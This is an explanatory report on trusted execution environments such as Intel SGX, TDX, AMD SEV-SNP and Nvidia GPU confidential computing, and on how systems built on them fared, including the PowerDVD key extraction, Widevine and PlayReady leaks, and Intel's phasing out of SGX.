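# How deployed systems that relied on trusted hardware for their security have fared

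## How enclaves and remote attestation work

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature designed to protect a program's code and data even from whoever controls the machine's operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm all sell chips with TEEs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) reached PC processors in 2015, and Nvidia has since added a TEE to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models. Companies have used TEEs in the only software licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC, in blockchains meant to keep transactions private, in the servers where the messaging app Signal matches its users' address books, and more recently in cloud services that process private messages with AI.

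A TEE treats the machine's owner or operator as a possible attacker. In most computer security, by contrast, the operating system restricts programs and the administrator can read anything on the machine. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021), a paper written at Intel, describes the commercial appeal for cloud companies, which would like to tell customers that they can run workloads on a host without trusting it with their data. Similarly, in the case of the Blu-ray player, the film studio distrusts the person who bought the PC.

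A TEE is supposed to keep the operator out. It is also supposed to provide a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted, as the security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Without the attestation, isolation would be of little use to a remote customer, because a dishonest operator could run the program in a simulator, read everything, and report that all was well.

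### Inside an SGX enclave

SGX protects one part of a program, which Intel calls an enclave. The developer puts the sensitive code there and lists in advance the calls allowed between the enclave and the rest of the program. The operating system, though untrusted, loads the enclave by copying its code and data into a reserved region of memory. The processor records which enclave each page of that memory belongs to and blocks any access to a page from outside its enclave.

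During loading, the processor also computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies the enclave's initial code and data. According to *SoK* (better known as SGX.Fail), a survey of SGX attacks by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, the measurement covers the parts that the developer chose to measure. A second hash identifies the developer by the key that signed the enclave. A measurement does not describe what a program does, so anyone who receives one has to learn from another source which program it belongs to, usually from published source code that they can compile themselves.

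Enclave data is readable only inside the processor, in its registers and caches, and the chip encrypts it before sending it to the memory modules. How well this encryption protects against someone with physical access depends a good deal on the chip's generation. The early SGX chips had a dedicated encryption engine that kept a tree of counters and checksums over the protected region. If anyone altered an encrypted value or put back an old one (a replay), the processor detected it and locked up until a reboot (Kisand and Randmets, 2025, *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*). An observer also could not tell whether two successive writes stored the same value.

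The tree was expensive. Checking it meant extra memory traffic, and Intel wanted enclaves big enough for whole cloud applications. So for servers with several processors Intel dropped it and substituted cheaper guards against malicious software: a marker bit that shows whether an enclave wrote a given line of memory, and a check at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same protected location. Johnson and colleagues are open about the price. Software attackers gain nothing from the change, but the new design no longer protects against someone who alters or replays memory through the hardware. In a technical paper on its current chips, Intel (2026) gives similar ratings for SGX and for TDX, its later technology for whole virtual machines. Against a physical attacker the protections compare like this:

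| Memory protection | Reading memory | Altering memory | Replaying old contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX, with the counter tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current SGX and TDX, "logical integrity" mode | Partial | No | No |
| Current SGX and TDX, "cryptographic integrity" mode | Partial | Partial | No |

"Partial" in the first column means that the encryption protects the data from someone who sees the encrypted contents once, such as after a theft, but not from someone who keeps watching them, because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

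An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so it has to seal any data it will need later. Sealing means encrypting the data before the operating system writes it to disk. The processor derives the sealing key from its own secret and the enclave's identity. The developer can tie the key to the enclave's measurement, so that only the identical program on the same machine can unseal the data, or to the developer's signing key, so that any of that developer's enclaves on the machine can.

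Even strong encryption cannot prove that a sealed file is the latest version, so a malicious operating system can give the enclave last week's file. In a payment application, this "rollback" restores coins that the user has already spent. The operating system can also start several copies of the same enclave, all able to read the same sealed data, and SGX provides no way to tell them apart. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 published designs and found 14 vulnerable to such cloning, including three that already used a counter to prevent rollback.

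### Quotes and the chain back to Intel

When a user wants to send a secret to an enclave on a remote server, the enclave first obtains a report from the processor. The report contains the enclave's measurement, the developer's identity and a few bytes of the enclave's own data, typically the hash of a public key. The enclave passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, which Intel wrote and signed. The Quoting Enclave checks that the report comes from the same machine and signs its contents with the attestation key, producing a quote. The user verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and only then opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and sends the secret.

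Remote attestation depends on the attestation key, which a chain of certificates connects to Intel. Each processor holds a provisioning root key in its fuses, and Intel keeps a copy. The chip and Intel can each derive the same Provisioning Certification Key from this root key and the chip's patch level, and Intel publishes a certificate for the derived key. On the machine, another Intel enclave uses the certification key to certify the attestation key that the Quoting Enclave has generated. A verifier checks the chain from the quote to the attestation key, then to the certification key, and finally to Intel. On servers with several processors, the processors also generate shared random keys, and the operator registers the machine with Intel, whose registration service receives the shared provisioning key.

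Users therefore cannot avoid trusting Intel. Kisand and Randmets state the assumption that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel is honest and uncompromised. Outsiders can do little to check for back doors because the insides of Intel's processors are almost entirely opaque to them.

The chain just described belongs to the later of Intel's two attestation schemes. In the older one, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the chip fetched its attestation key from an Intel server during set-up. It used that key to make group signatures, which prove that some genuine chip in a group signed a message without revealing which one. The verifier forwarded each quote to Intel's online Attestation Service (IAS), which returned a verdict. EPID protected PC owners' privacy, but in its unlinkable mode not even Intel could trace a signature to a machine, so nobody could use a quote made with a stolen key to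 identify the chip the key came from.

The later scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), uses ordinary digital signatures and certificates. Cloud providers download the certificates in bulk, and anyone can build a verification service, even on a network with no internet connection. Intel closed the EPID service on April 2, 2025, and Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* now lists DCAP's method as the only one SGX supports. With DCAP, the verifier checks the attestation and decides what to accept, but the certificates, the revocation lists and the data on which patches count as current still come from Intel.

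### When a machine is out of date

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for an enclave to be secure. It consists of the processor, its microcode (updatable low-level code inside the chip), Intel's own enclaves and the software library that runs beneath the developer's code. When somebody finds a flaw in the TCB, Intel carries out a TCB recovery. Intel releases a patch with a higher security version number, then issues certificates and reference data that let verifiers tell patched machines from unpatched ones. The chip derives its keys partly from the version number, and an unpatched chip cannot derive the keys for a higher version.

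SGX patches can be slow to reach machines. SGX does not trust the operating system to confirm that it has been patched, so the patches have mostly arrived through the BIOS, the motherboard's start-up firmware. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six motherboard makers' responses to six SGX vulnerabilities and found that the makers had released updates for half of their product lines about 52 days after publication. Owners then had to install the updates, usually by hand. On some machines, Intel has since allowed certain microcode patches to take effect without a new BIOS once the operator has shut down every enclave, but other patches still require a BIOS update.

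In the meantime, a verifier sees a status. "UpToDate" and "OutOfDate" are self-explanatory. "ConfigurationNeeded" means that the patches are in place but a risky setting is on, such as hyper-threading, which runs two streams of instructions on one processor core. "SWHardeningNeeded" means that the enclave's own code must contain a countermeasure. Intel concedes in a footnote that its verification data cannot show whether it does contain one, so the verifier has to check the source code.

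Verifiers can request Intel's "early" reference data, which lets them identify an affected machine as "OutOfDate" on the day a flaw is disclosed, but by default they get the same data twelve months later. Under the schedule in Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the TDX flaws that Intel disclosed on February 10, 2026 will not change the default result until February 10, 2027.

Intel's reason is that marking every unpatched machine at once could cut off a large share of a service's users. Intel tells verifiers that a status other than UpToDate is "relatively common" after a recovery and that they may need to accept it within well-defined limits. This is sensible for a business, but it means that a quote from a machine with a publicly known vulnerability can pass verification. Recovery also cannot undo leaks that happened before the patch, and a stolen attestation key keeps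 working with any verifier that still accepts the old version.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A confidential virtual machine avoids the laborious work of splitting a program in two. The processor protects an entire operating system and its applications from the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

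AMD began encrypting virtual machines' memory in 2016 and their processor registers in 2017, on the assumption that the hypervisor might have vulnerabilities but was not malicious. For SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) assumed that the hypervisor, start-up firmware and devices were malicious, and added an integrity guarantee, meaning that a virtual machine that reads one of its private pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the processor records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page in a table and blocks writes from anyone else.

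TDX is more convenient than SGX, but anyone who wants to know what a TDX measurement stands for has much more to read. Kisand and Randmets point out that a TDX machine will usually contain the Linux kernel, many ordinary programs and a lot of third-party code, with no single file that lists what may cross the boundary. TDX also has no sealing. Fortanix, a confidential-computing company, notes that TDX attestation leads back to the same Intel root certificate as SGX attestation.

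Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation and continued it in Blackwell. It works only with a CPU that has TDX or AMD's SEV (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Nvidia's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Data for the GPU pass in encrypted form through "bounce buffers", which are ordinary memory that both sides can reach, and the GPU decrypts them into its own protected memory. If the CPU and GPU both support it, they can encrypt the link between them instead of using bounce buffers. The GPU has its own key fused into its hardware, starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and produces its own signed report.

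In practice, the GPU's attestation report depends on the CPU's, although Intel describes the two as independent environments with separate attestation services. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU with genuine firmware is in confidential mode, but the verifier learns from the virtual machine which program is using that GPU. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers who published TEE.fail, a 2025 attack on server memory, as saying that Nvidia's scheme uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so an attack on the virtual machine also breaks the GPU's attestation. Nvidia's part is also hard to check independently. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered documents, because the driver's kernel module was the only open-source component.

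### What breaks, and what vendors exclude

Flaws in the chip are the failures that vendors commit to fixing. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack let malicious software read any enclave data in the processor's cache, including attestation keys, and Intel responded with microcode updates. The 2026 Fabricked attack on AMD processors exploited two calls that the motherboard's firmware must make to lock the settings of the chip's internal memory routing. Tom's Hardware reported that malicious firmware could skip these calls, after which the host could read a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model, the list of attackers that a design must withstand, includes malicious firmware, so AMD could not disclaim responsibility for the flaw.

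Side channels leak secrets through timing, caches, power use or memory traffic instead of through a program's output. Some come from defects that a vendor can patch. Many arise only because programs share a cache, and for these, vendors expect developers to write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. In *TDXRay*, a notice about research that traced the memory accesses of TDX virtual machines, AMD says that every technique in that research falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

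Vendors also exclude physical attacks on running memory. The attacker places a memory interposer, a small circuit, between a memory module and its slot to observe or alter the traffic. In its 2020 paper, AMD excluded such attacks because it considered them very complex and thought they required local access and resources. Five years later, Schneier described TEE.fail as low-cost and low-complexity. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which an operator already has. Both AMD and Intel still exclude such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces that AMD will not release a mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged.

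This conflicts with the original promise, since the operator a TEE is supposed to protect against usually has physical access to the server. In the vendors' defense, a large cloud company has guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, and its customers probably have more to fear from a rogue administrator or a break-in over the network, both of which are in scope. But a customer who reasons that way is still trusting the company's premises and staff. A quote also contains no information about who has access to the machine, so the same quote could come from a guarded data center or somebody's garage.

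Developers are responsible for bugs in their enclave code, which van Schaik and colleagues note are outside SGX's threat model. An attacker may be able to exploit a memory error to run their own code inside the enclave and take its keys. Attestation does not detect this, because the flawed program is the one the developer published and its measurement still matches. TCB recovery does not help either. The developer has to release a corrected version with a new measurement, and every verifier has to stop accepting the old one.

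Any of these failures can break confidentiality, where the attacker reads something secret, or integrity, where the attacker changes the data or the computation, or gets a false account of it accepted. A disc player mainly needs confidentiality, to keep its decryption keys from leaking, while a blockchain also needs integrity, to keep its balances correct. A loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity because attestation itself depends on a secret. An attacker who reads out an attestation key has directly broken only confidentiality, but can then run any code outside SGX and sign quotes that present it as a genuine enclave.

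Claims about AI training depend almost entirely on integrity. An attested claim would state that a program with a given measurement trained a model whose weights have a given hash. It would also state that the program ran on genuine processors at a given patch level, that it used the data and amount of computation it recorded, and that nobody controlling the machines could have altered the program or its record during the run. The claim doesn't have to reveal any secrets, but an attacker who extracted a single attestation key might be able to sign a false one.

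## Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs and other copy protection built on trusted hardware

On April 25, 2017, the Taiwanese software company CyberLink (2017) announced PowerDVD 17, the first program that could play Ultra HD (4K) Blu-ray discs on a PC. It needed one of Intel's newest processors because it depended on SGX. Researchers later extracted an attestation key from an older, unpatched processor and used it to forge a quote. CyberLink's server accepted the quote and sent them the disc keys.

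Any player has to hold the keys that decrypt the film. A living-room player keeps them in a closed appliance, but the owner of a PC can attach a debugger to an ordinary program and read its memory, so film studios distrust PCs. Ultra HD discs therefore require a secure execution environment when the player is a PC, according to *SGX.Fail*, a 2023 talk by Genkin and Garman about the study of PowerDVD. In 2017 SGX could provide one.

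Ultra HD Blu-ray discs use version 2 of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which an industry consortium maintains. To play a disc, the player shows the drive a valid certificate, and the drive returns an identifier for the disc. The player then uses its own device keys to compute the disc's media key from a block of data on the disc, the Media Key Block. The media key and the identifier together yield another key, which decrypts the key to the film. The device keys and the certificate would be the most useful to an attacker, because they work on every disc whose maker has not revoked them.

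Older software players came with their decryption keys inside the program. Van Schaik and colleagues reverse-engineered PowerDVD 20 and found that it ships without any AACS 2 keys. Instead, one enclave contacts CyberLink's server, goes through remote attestation, and receives a package of keys, which it seals on the PC. A second enclave uses the keys to decrypt discs. CyberLink had also encrypted the second enclave's code, but the key to that code came in the same package, so anyone who passed the attestation check received both the AACS 2 keys and the key to the code that used them.

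### How Foreshadow reads an enclave

The researchers got past the check with Foreshadow, an attack on Intel processors that became public on August 14, 2018. It exploits the fact that processors save time by starting instructions before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to run them, then discarding the results if it isn't.

Every memory access goes through a page table, where the operating system records the physical location of each page of a program's memory. If the table marks a page as absent, the access has to fail. Affected processors stopped the access slightly late, and in the meantime they gave later instructions whatever the fastest cache held for the physical address listed in the table, even if it belonged to an enclave. Those instructions could use a byte of that data to choose which of 256 places in the attacker's own memory to load. The processor then discarded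 the byte, but the chosen place stayed in the cache. The attacker could learn the byte by timing an access to each of the 256 places and seeing which was fastest.

An SGX attacker controls the operating system and can mark any page as absent. The attacker can also bring the secret into the cache by moving enclave pages out of protected memory and loading them back, which SGX lets the operating system do. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that this works without running the enclave, so its developer can't write code that prevents the leak. The attacker can also read secrets held in the processor's registers, because SGX saves the registers to enclave memory whenever something interrupts the enclave.

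Intel's microcode update clears the cache each time the processor leaves an enclave. Owners also have to turn off hyper-threading, because it would let an attacker's program share that cache while the enclave runs. Later processor generations do not have the flaw.

### A forged quote and real disc keys

The researchers' test machine had a Core i7-6820HQ, a processor from Intel's 2015 Skylake generation, and lacked the Foreshadow update. PowerDVD played Ultra HD discs on it even though such a machine has the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE under EPID.

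After extracting the machine's attestation key, van Schaik and colleagues wrote an imitation of Intel's Quoting Enclave, an ordinary program that could sign a quote containing any measurement. They ran CyberLink's key-fetching enclave outside SGX, where they could observe everything it did, and used a quote from the imitation to tell the server that the enclave was running inside SGX. The server could not detect the imitation because the quote was signed with a genuine Intel key and contained the measurement CyberLink expected. The server sent production device keys and a certificate.

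To check that the keys worked, the team added AACS 2 support to the open-source player VLC and played an unmodified Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer without SGX. They reported their results to CyberLink and Intel. They considered AACS 2 itself well designed and blamed the break on its reliance on SGX.

The researchers used only software, so their attack was within SGX's threat model. It required a lot of expertise, including to undo CyberLink's code obfuscation, but a pirate group needs to do that work only once and can then copy the keys like any other file. The researchers showed that the theft was possible but did not show that pirates had carried it out.

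### Why CyberLink accepted unpatched machines

CyberLink could have refused keys to any machine with a known flaw, but it would have been reluctant to do so because PC manufacturers typically took weeks or months to release fixes. Van Schaik and colleagues collected every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI, and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first fix for one of six SGX flaws on a particular product. The median delay between a flaw becoming public and its first fix ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo.

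Those figures understate the industry's delays, because the survey counts only fixes that were released and leaves out products that never received one. They also exclude the time customers took to install a fix, and some would have put off a BIOS update that could disable the motherboard if it went wrong. For comparison, van Schaik and colleagues cite research in which 78.8% of ordinary software vulnerabilities had a fix by the day they became public.

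Windows delivered microcode faster, but this did not solve CyberLink's problem. Microsoft distributed the microcode for three of the six flaws within a week and for all six within 83 days. However, Windows loads microcode after the chip has derived its attestation keys, so under EPID a PC patched this way still counted as unpatched. A strict rule would therefore have shut out some customers whose PCs already had the fix, as well as others whose manufacturers had never offered a BIOS update.

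CyberLink had to either turn away a large part of an audience that SGX had already made small, or give valuable keys to machines that could be broken using public information. It chose to keep its customers. In late 2022, more than four years after Foreshadow became public, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* said on its website that PowerDVD would probably keep trusting unpatched machines and therefore remain exposed to nearly all known SGX attacks.

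The choice was commercially understandable, but it meant that attestation gave little protection. Checking quotes could still exclude a simulator whose author had no Intel key, but not an attacker who owned an old PC, and such PCs were easy to buy. CyberLink, which decided which quotes to accept, also had an incentive to be lenient. It would have faced the complaints if it had refused too many, while much of the loss from a leaked key would have fallen on the studios.

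Genkin and Garman blame part of the problem on Intel's use of a single attestation service for everyone. Some SGX applications need Intel to distrust vulnerable machines immediately, while others need months for their users to update. In the same study, they used such a delay to extract the master key of Secret Network, a privacy blockchain.

### Revoking keys on discs that already exist

AACS has a second defense, designed on the assumption that some keys will leak. The system assigns each player to a leaf of a very large binary tree and gives it a set of keys that depends on its position. Manufacturers put a Media Key Block on each new disc. Every player except the revoked ones can use this block to work out the media key, which is needed to decrypt the film.

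PowerDVD gives each installation 253 keys, which corresponds to a section of the tree with about four million positions. Van Schaik and colleagues compared Media Key Blocks from published discs and found that the consortium revoked nine ranges covering 45 players between versions 61 and 70, and one range of 1,000 between versions 70 and 72.

Discs already in shops and homes keep their old key blocks, so a stolen key will always decrypt those films, even after it is revoked. The consortium also has to discover which key leaked. AACS 2.1 helps by using several media keys for one disc, a form of traitor tracing in which a pirated copy can reveal the group of players that produced it. Van Schaik and colleagues recommended that CyberLink split its customers into small groups with different keys and use the tracing feature, so that it could revoke one group's keys without affecting the rest.

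Their advice would limit the damage from each leak but would not fix the attestation check. Revoking a disc key does not revoke the Intel attestation key that the thief used to get it. As long as CyberLink's server accepted out-of-date machines, the thief could presumably have forged another quote and asked for new disc keys. EPID's unlinkable signatures would have made it hard to connect the second request to the first.

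A studio can tolerate this better than many other users of attestation could. It loses some sales on the films that leak, and can try to protect the next release. But when a quote serves as evidence that a computation took place, discovering that an attestation key leaked casts doubt on every quote the key could have signed. Revoking the key stops new forgeries from being accepted, but doesn't show which earlier quotes were forged.

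### Widevine on Android phones

Streaming services also rely on trusted hardware. Widevine, Google's copy-protection system, has several security levels. At the highest, L1, the phone handles keys and decrypts video inside a TEE. At L3, software does both without hardware protection.

Most Android phones get their TEE from Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for Android and a secure world for a few trusted applications. In 2021, *Wideshears* described how Zhao, a researcher at 360 Alpha Lab, broke the Widevine application in Qualcomm's version of the secure world on a Pixel 4 XL. Zhao found a bug in the code that handles requests to decrypt video, so the attack did not need a flaw in the processor. Using this bug and the memory that the two worlds share, Zhao located the application in physical memory, read and wrote there, and stole a key from the secure world.

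Zhao's conference slides show that the attack also extracted the phone's keybox, which contains the root secret the phone uses to identify itself to Widevine. The keybox plays much the same role as the attestation key in the PowerDVD attack, and someone who has it can try to pass off a program as a genuine phone. According to the slides, nobody had published a successful exploit of Qualcomm's TEE in the previous five years, although billions of devices used the company's chips. Qualcomm's code was closed and hard to debug, so the long gap may be due as much to the difficulty of looking for flaws as to the quality of the code.

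Google can revoke devices whose keys have leaked. On June 23, 2021, the licensing service DRMtoday noticed that Google had apparently begun enforcing permanent revocations. The change affected so many license requests that DRMtoday asked Google whether it was intentional, according to the status notice preserved in Pingoru's *Google enforcing permanent device revocation* (2021). It is unclear whether Google was responding to Zhao's attack or to other leaks. Revocation has since become routine enough that Axinom, another licensing company, added separate error codes for temporary and permanent Widevine revocations in February 2026, according to its *Release Notes*.

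Even so, a guide by the video software company Fora Soft says that L1 has no public break that works on devices in general, whereas researchers publicly broke the software-only L3 in 2019. The keys that leak from L1 come from individual devices. This is a real advantage for hardware, because an attacker has to find a vulnerable model and extract its keys, and may then lose them to revocation.

### The PlayReady certificates

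Microsoft's PlayReady, which Disney+, Netflix and Prime Video use, has similar security levels. SL2000 relies on software. According to Microsoft's *Product Overview*, the company worked with the media industry on a new version and introduced SL3000, which has stricter requirements for the TEE. Each PlayReady device has a certificate that shows license servers its identity and security level.

SL2000 material had already leaked by December 2024, when Microsoft had it removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the notice published by GitHub (2024), the files allowed people to pirate protected content. A more serious leak followed in mid-2025, when an account called Widevineleak posted both SL2000 and SL3000 certificates on GitHub, according to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* (July 30, 2025). The SL3000 certificates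 could have allowed pirates to decrypt 4K streams.

Microsoft demanded that GitHub remove the SL3000 files, which confirmed that they were genuine. GitHub took down the files and two copies, but the SL2000 certificates stayed online. Amazon suspended Prime Video accounts that had used leaked certificates. TorrentFreak's report does not establish how the certificates leaked. Somebody may have extracted them from a device's TEE, or they may have come from a manufacturer. If they came from a manufacturer, the protection would have failed even if the TEEs worked perfectly, because a license server checks only the certificate.

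A takedown can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the lasting remedy is revocation. Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation* describes a list of compromised clients that license servers check before issuing a license. Microsoft requires operators to update the list once a week. Each entry identifies the certificate of a device model or a company, so revoking one could cut off many honest owners at once. But an operator can set its server to ignore particular entries. Microsoft offers this exception as a way for companies to control where their content goes. It also lets a streaming service make the same choice as CyberLink and keep serving devices it knows are compromised.

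According to Fora Soft (2026), Microsoft introduced a new revocation list with version 4.8 of its server software, which it announced to partners on June 11, 2026. It stopped updating the previous list, citing the limited memory of hardware TEEs. A license server on older software will keep running without an error but miss all new revocations. Fora Soft interprets the new version as Microsoft's response to the 2025 leak. If that is right, the full response took about eleven months, though Microsoft could have added the leaked certificates to the old list much earlier.

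Revocation also works only if a banned client can't easily return under a new identity. *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)*, an August 2025 report by the research company Security Explorations, describes weak authentication in the service that issues identity certificates to PlayReady clients on Windows 10 and 11, which makes fake client identities possible. The company had reported a related problem with license servers in 2022, and Microsoft decided it was not a bug.

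### What delay and cost are worth

Copy protection can serve a studio's purpose even if someone eventually breaks it, as long as copying takes long enough and costs enough that most people pay to watch the film, particularly while it is new. Its designers plainly expect leaks, since they would otherwise have no use for revocation lists and traitor tracing.

PowerDVD did reasonably well at making the attack difficult. The average disc buyer could not have carried it out, and even specialists had to put in considerable work. But that difficulty helps a studio much less when a single success is enough, because one group with the keys can decrypt a film and put it online for everyone else to download.

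The record on delay is weaker. Foreshadow became public less than sixteen months after CyberLink announced PowerDVD 17. PowerDVD went on accepting unpatched machines, so SGX then offered little resistance to anyone who knew the attack. Much of the remaining obstacle was CyberLink's obfuscation, the sort of protection SGX was supposed to improve on. Once someone has valid device keys, the system no longer delays them on discs already made, and a new disc is safe only if the consortium has identified and revoked those keys before the manufacturer writes the disc's key block.

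Streaming services are in a stronger position because a player has to request a license from them. They can refuse the next request from a revoked device, even for an old film, and they can suspend the customer's account. They also run the servers. According to its *PlayReady API* release notes, Axinom installed a PlayReady security update dated October 26, 2024, on December 2. That took 37 days, only somewhat faster than the PC makers' median of 52, but the update then applied to the whole service without any action by viewers.

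The disc scheme restricted honest customers, who needed Windows and a processor with SGX to play the discs on a PC. Intel removed SGX from its eleventh-generation and newer Core processors, and it confirms that Ultra HD discs do not play on PCs with those processors. The modified VLC player in the researchers' demonstration needed neither Windows nor SGX.

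## Intel's withdrawal of SGX from client chips and then from servers

A system built on SGX can lose the basis for its security even if nobody attacks it, because Intel can stop putting SGX in new processors, stop patching old ones, or close the service that checks their attestation quotes. Intel has done each of these to some customers since 2021.

### Removal from PC processors

Intel first dropped SGX from its desktop processors with the eleventh-generation Core chips, known as Rocket Lake. It introduced them in early 2021, according to CRN's *Intel Axes 11th-Gen Core Desktop Chips, Last Line Of 14nm CPUs*, less than four years after CyberLink announced PowerDVD 17. Intel's datasheet for the chips (2022) lists SGX and three other features under "Deprecated Technologies" and gives no reason.

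"Deprecated" often means that a feature still works but developers should stop relying on it. Intel (2025) is clearer in the twelfth-generation datasheet, where it states that the processor no longer supports the listed technologies, again without giving a reason.

In its support article for disc owners, Intel treats every Core processor from the eleventh generation onward as lacking SGX. But its product page for the Core i9-11900KB, an eleventh-generation processor from a different chip family, lists SGX as available. Buyers who wanted SGX therefore had to look up the exact model.

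Some owners of new PCs presumably learned of the change when an Ultra HD Blu-ray disc would not play, since Intel's article is written for people who see an SGX-related error in PowerDVD. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reported the problem on January 14, 2022, most of a year after Intel introduced Rocket Lake. Ordinary 1080p Blu-ray discs were unaffected.

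CyberLink could not restore playback with an update, because no software can add SGX to a processor. On its support page *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies*, CyberLink told customers that it was "no longer feasible" to support Ultra HD playback on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. It advised those who wanted to keep watching to stay with a seventh- to tenth-generation Core processor. Future Intel drivers and firmware might drop SGX on these older machines too, so CyberLink told customers to check that SGX would still work before updating Windows or an Intel driver.

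This advice was reasonable for someone with a disc collection but bad for security, because customers who became wary of updates would tend to have out-of-date machines.

According to *PowerDVD unable to play UHD-BD video*, from the PC maker Dell, Intel recommends against using SGX on Comet Lake as well as Rocket Lake. But Comet Lake chips belong to the tenth generation, which CyberLink was still recommending. Dell says that PowerDVD is "working as designed" when it refuses to play the discs. That is accurate, since the studios wanted a player that would refuse to run without protected hardware, though they presumably had not expected Intel to withdraw that hardware.

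### The end of EPID attestation

PCs that still had SGX also depended on Intel's online Attestation Service, which checked quotes under the older EPID scheme. Intel gave notice that it would close the service on April 2, 2025, and later confirmed that it had shut down every version of the interface on that date. It had already limited access to the development version on September 29, 2024, according to its *End of Life Announcement*.

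Intel said that many of the products that used EPID were past or near the end of their servicing lifetimes, and that its newer products supported only the later scheme, DCAP. Users could migrate either by adopting DCAP and checking quotes themselves or by using Intel Trust Authority, a hosted service in which Intel checks the quotes.

A company that ran its own servers needed new code at both ends to take the first option. The servers had to produce quotes with a different kind of signature. The verifier, which had previously just read Intel's answer, had to obtain and evaluate certificates, revocation lists and patch data. If the servers were too old for DCAP, the company also had to replace them.

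A developer whose enclaves ran on customers' PCs could not replace the hardware. After the closure, a PC that supported only EPID could still run enclaves and unseal old data, but it could no longer have Intel verify a new quote. PowerDVD relied on EPID when van Schaik and colleagues studied it. An installation that had already sealed its disc keys on the PC may have kept working, but it is unclear how CyberLink has handled new installations since April 2025.

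The closure also meant that anyone who had stored an EPID quote without Intel's verdict could no longer get one. With DCAP, a verifier can check a stored quote again later without contacting Intel, provided someone saved the certificates and patch data while Intel still published them.

DCAP users also have to keep up with changes by Intel, which has scheduled the retirement of older versions of the interface they use to download certificates and asked them to move to version 4. The move is routine for a service with active developers, but the retirement could stop an abandoned service from verifying anything new.

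### From "no plans" to the last Xeon

Intel was bringing SGX to its mainstream servers at about the time it dropped the technology from PCs. The PC withdrawal gave server customers good reason to wonder whether they would lose SGX too. Intel said in an undated support note that there were "currently no plans to deprecate" SGX on the supported Xeon Scalable processors, its main server line.

The note referred customers to a blog post by Anil Rao, an Intel vice president. The post named organizations that were building services on SGX, including the insurer Swiss Re and the University of California, San Francisco. The university had used an SGX-based service to validate medical algorithms on other institutions' data without exposing patients' records. Intel's support article for people who could no longer play their discs refers to the same post.

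Intel was still promoting SGX in the summer of 2026. A slide in its *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) advertised "market leading" SGX and TDX in the Xeon 6+ server processors, which Intel launched on June 1. The launch announcement also listed both among the chips' built-in security features.

On October 9, just over four months later, Intel announced that SGX would end with its coming Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon processors and that it would concentrate on TDX instead. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s.

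Diamond Rapids, the last processor with SGX, is not yet on sale. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, described the chips at two exhibitors' booths at a supercomputing conference in November, one of them in a running server, and gave 2027 as the launch year. Customers who buy these servers will already know that the successors won't run the same enclaves.

Intel's support note covered only the processors it supported at the time and the plans it had then, so the withdrawal did not strictly contradict it. But a service may take years to build and then run for a decade, so its developers needed a commitment about the future, and "currently no plans" described only Intel's intentions at the time.

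### Intel's reasons

Intel presents the change as an adaptation to how customers use the cloud, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). LeMagIT interprets this as an implicit admission that AMD, whose technology had protected whole virtual machines from the beginning, had made the better choice for hosting companies.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Конец эпохи SGX*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that one of Intel's main arguments was that cloud companies had adopted TDX. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba all offer it, and Red Hat, Canonical and VMware are developing software support. Antipov thinks SGX's main problem is that it is hard to use. Adapting a program makes sense for a small critical component, but it becomes a burden for a customer with thousands of virtual servers.

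None of these reasons concerns the attacks on SGX. The attacks may have influenced Intel privately, but the commercial reasons are enough to explain the switch. Security would also have been a weak argument for moving to TDX, because TDX is about as exposed to physical attacks on memory, and researchers have broken it too.

Intel's future work will go into TDX. Antipov mentions TDX Connect, an extension that brings attached devices such as AI accelerators into the protected environment. Antipov also mentions cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers and a collaboration with Nvidia to protect AI workloads across both companies' chips.

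### What SGX customers have to do now

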